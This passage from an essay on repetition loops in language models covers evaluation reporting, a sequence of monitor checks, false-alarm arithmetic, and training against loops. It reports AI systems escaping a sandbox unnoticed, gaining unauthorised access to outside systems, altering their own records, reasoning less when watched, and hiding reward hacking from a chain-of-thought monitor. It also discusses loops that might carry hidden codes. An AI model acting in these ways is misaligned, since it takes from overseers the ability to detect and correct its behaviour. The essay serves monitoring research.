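To correct for difficulty, evaluators need a measure of difficulty that looping has not affected. Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 contest problems in each set by the model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8, then compared looping under greedy decoding on the five easiest and five hardest. If they had ranked the problems by greedy accuracy, a problem could have looked hard only because the model looped on it.

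Retries are fair if they depend only on whether the response looped, not on whether it was correct, and if every model gets the same number. Cardoso and colleagues point out that production systems may retry with another model or decoding method. The score then applies to the whole system. Retries and live loop detection also use computing time, so an evaluator who allows them should report the extra time.

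Evaluators should publish the looping rate, the scores on all runs and on finished runs, and the settings that affect them. For the example, a sufficient note might read: "60% correct overall, 75% of finished runs; 20% looped (same 30 tokens at least 20 times); temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, limit 32,768 tokens, no penalties or retries." Evaluators should separately count responses that reach the limit without looping, because a larger limit might let them finish.

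Cardoso and colleagues already do part of this in their document transcription benchmark, which lists the degeneration rate beside quality and cost. Their larger model scored 0.925 for quality and degenerated on 0.40% of pages, while the smaller scored 0.911 and degenerated on 0.20%. A company that transcribes millions of pages might reasonably prefer the smaller model, but it could not make that choice from the quality scores alone.

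### Checks for monitors, from cheap to costly

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well. The order of the checks below is an inference from how much effort each one takes and what it can show. Researchers have tried most of these checks separately, but not as a sequence for investigating loops.

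| Check | What it can justify | Evidence for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the raw text | Making the later checks | Tests of monitors that look for other misconduct |
| Detect the loop | Stopping or retrying the run | Tests on real loops |
| Rerun with other settings | Blaming the settings, at least in part | Tests on real loops |
| Change the input | Saying whether the repetition varies with that input | Inference from information theory |
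| Delete or replace the repeats | Saying whether the model uses them | Tests mainly on filler tokens |
| Test for hidden content | Suspecting a code | Tests mainly on codes that researchers planted |

Monitors should save the raw text before any software removes repeated words. The log should include the exact tokens, the sampling settings and the reason the run stopped. Verbatim loops compress well, so they take little space to store.

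The log should include the chain of thought where the monitor has access to it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, used GPT-4o to detect reward hacking in a stronger model's programming work. Reward hacking means earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. GPT-4o detected it much more reliably when it was given the reasoning than when it was given only the actions and outputs. The experiment did not test loops, but the result is a reason to keep the reasoning even when part of it looks useless.

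Evaluators can also use old logs to correct mistakes in earlier searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing one of the cases. That case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only after identifying the missing set in August.

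Searching for repeated text takes almost no compute and shows where a loop starts. The monitor should then check what came just before it, because a tool that returned no output, or reasoning that contradicts the written answer, may explain the loop without further tests. Detecting a loop is enough to justify stopping the run, but it doesn't show that the repetition carries no information.

The monitor can rerun the model with other settings, both from the original prompt and from the text just before the loop. An agent that can send messages or change files needs a test environment for this, or it may repeat real actions. If the loop disappears at a higher temperature, the original settings helped sustain it, but it could still have carried a message, because more randomness could disrupt a code too. If the loop keeps coming back, the monitor should check the prompt or the task for faults.

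A monitor can test whether repetition carries information by changing one part of the input at a time and recording whether the repeated words, their number or their position also changes. If a rule predicts these changes in new transcripts, the repetition carries information, though perhaps only about how hard the problem is. If nothing changes, the monitor can rule out information about the parts it varied, but not about other parts. For example, a model might repeat itself differently when it classifies the input as a test, and a monitor that varied only the arithmetic would miss this.

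**Deleting or replacing the repeats** to see whether the answers change can require many runs. If the model is right 70% of the time with the repeats and 50% without them, about 90 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes nearly 1,400 runs of each. If the answers do not change, any effect is probably smaller than the test could detect. If they do change, the monitor also needs to run the version that replaces the repeats with neutral tokens.

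Tests for hidden content, such as paraphrase tests and measuring the steganographic gap, need other models and sometimes extra training. They make most sense once evaluators have found that the repetition varies with the input or affects what the model does. High stakes can justify testing sooner. If an agent repeats a phrase 40 times and then tries to switch off its own logging, the operator should stop it and investigate everything at once, regardless of what the simpler checks would have shown.

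### Why most alarms on repetition will be false

Suppose a monitor scans a million transcripts, one in a hundred contains a loop, and one loop in a thousand carries a hidden message. If the monitor raises an alarm at every loop, only ten of its 10,000 alarms will be correct. These rates are invented, and the true share of loops with a hidden message could be zero, in which case every alarm would be false.

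When messages are rare, even a fairly good follow-up test will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose there are 10 messages among about 10,000 empty loops. A test that catches 90% of the messages and wrongly flags 5% of the empty loops will flag nine messages and about 500 empty loops, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. A second test of the same quality would leave about eight messages and 25 empty loops, making roughly one alarm in four correct, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests wrongly flag useful filler as a code, the second will remove few of those errors.

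Repetition also has to be more common in texts with messages than in texts without them to count as evidence of one. If one in a thousand transcripts carried a message, and loops were equally common with and without one, a transcript with a loop would still have a one in a thousand chance of carrying a message. Nobody has measured these rates for deployed models.

Discarding every loop would avoid the false alarms but lose all ten messages, along with evidence of other problems, such as the wrong answer keys that led to some of Claude Opus 4.6's answer thrashing. A compromise that takes little effort is to keep all the loops and examine a random sample. A sample of 500 of the 10,000 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten messages. The monitor should also examine the loops that came before consequential actions, since mistakes there do the most harm.

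Anthropic used a similar two-stage approach when it widened its search for unauthorised internet access to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs such as public IP addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, or one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The first scan would have been useless as an alarm, but it reduced the number of transcripts Claude had to review by 98%. A loop detector can filter transcripts in the same way, provided that people do not treat a flag as grounds for suspicion.

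### How much can monitors still learn from the text?

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the research paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including some that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about six minutes. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, a short, tidy chain of thought or the absence of a loop is weaker evidence that nothing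 else happened.

Models have also become better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that frontier models had little control over their reasoning and treated this as reassuring. By November, the company expected models to become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some design changes improve models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what the chain contains. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

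Watching actions alone doesn't make up for this. AISI had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

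凤凰网 also reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs in one evaluation. A monitor who changes the input to see whether repetition varies should therefore also vary signs of testing. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew that a monitor was watching, so a lower looping rate under observation could be due only to there being less text. Some agents also tried to alter their own records, which is a good reason to store logs where the agent cannot reach them.

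AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. None of the published figures concern loops, so applying them to repetition is an inference. But models also have the most opportunity to loop during long reasoning, and a monitor that skips everything after the first repeated sentence could miss what the model does once it recovers.

### Should developers train models not to repeat themselves?

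Training can greatly reduce looping. Cardoso and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input. For each scanned page x, they paired a preferred transcription y₊ with a rejected one y₋, using looping outputs as rejected examples. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the preferred transcription becomes more probable, and the loop less probable, relative to the frozen copy. Combined with ordinary training on correct transcriptions, the method cut degeneration by up to 87.6% without lowering quality. This is good evidence for training against loops in transcription,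 where the output is only the transcribed text and the training can't remove reasoning that a monitor needs.

Zheng and colleagues reduced repetition in a compressed model's reasoning without penalising repetition. They trained the model on responses it generated itself, moving its next-token probabilities at each position towards those of the uncompressed original, even after it had made a mistake. Within 100 training steps, the share of repeated tokens late in its responses fell from about a fifth to about 1%. Early in training, they cut responses off at 4,096 tokens so that little of the training would be on repeated text.

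This version of Qwen3-1.7B also solved 69.3% of the MATH-500 problems with two-bit weights, compared with 60.6% for the best rival method. The gain comes from the whole procedure, not just from the absence of loops. Still, the result fits the view of Pipis and colleagues that loops come from errors in learning.

Directly penalising what a model writes in its reasoning is riskier. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. Hacking-related wording fell by 61% over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to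 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

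The analogy with repetition is only partial, because a verbatim loop is itself written output, whereas a model can take a shortcut without writing about it. A penalty that removes the loop removes a real fault and the waste it causes. The danger is that whatever caused the loop may remain and be harder to notice. For example, Opus 4.6's answer thrashing often occurred on problems with a wrong answer key. Under a repetition penalty, a model might write the wrong answer once and stop, which would make the faulty key harder to detect.

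A training penalty could also change the form of the loop. The decoding penalty DRY led models to insert extra spaces into repeated text, and training could similarly lead them to reason in circles using different words, which most loop detectors miss. This is an inference from Google's incident and decoding experiments, and it could be wrong.

Developers could test whether penalising repeated reasoning hides conflicts between a model's working and its answers. They would train two copies of a model on the same problems, some with deliberately wrong answer keys, and penalise repeated reasoning in only one copy. They would then compare how often each copy produces verbatim and semantic loops, and how often it gives an answer that its own working contradicts. If the penalised copy looped less but gave more of these contradictory answers, the penalty would have hidden the conflict. In the meantime,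 developers can fix faulty tasks, train on the model's own responses as Zheng and colleagues did, and change the sampling settings. These steps can reduce loops without penalising the reasoning text.
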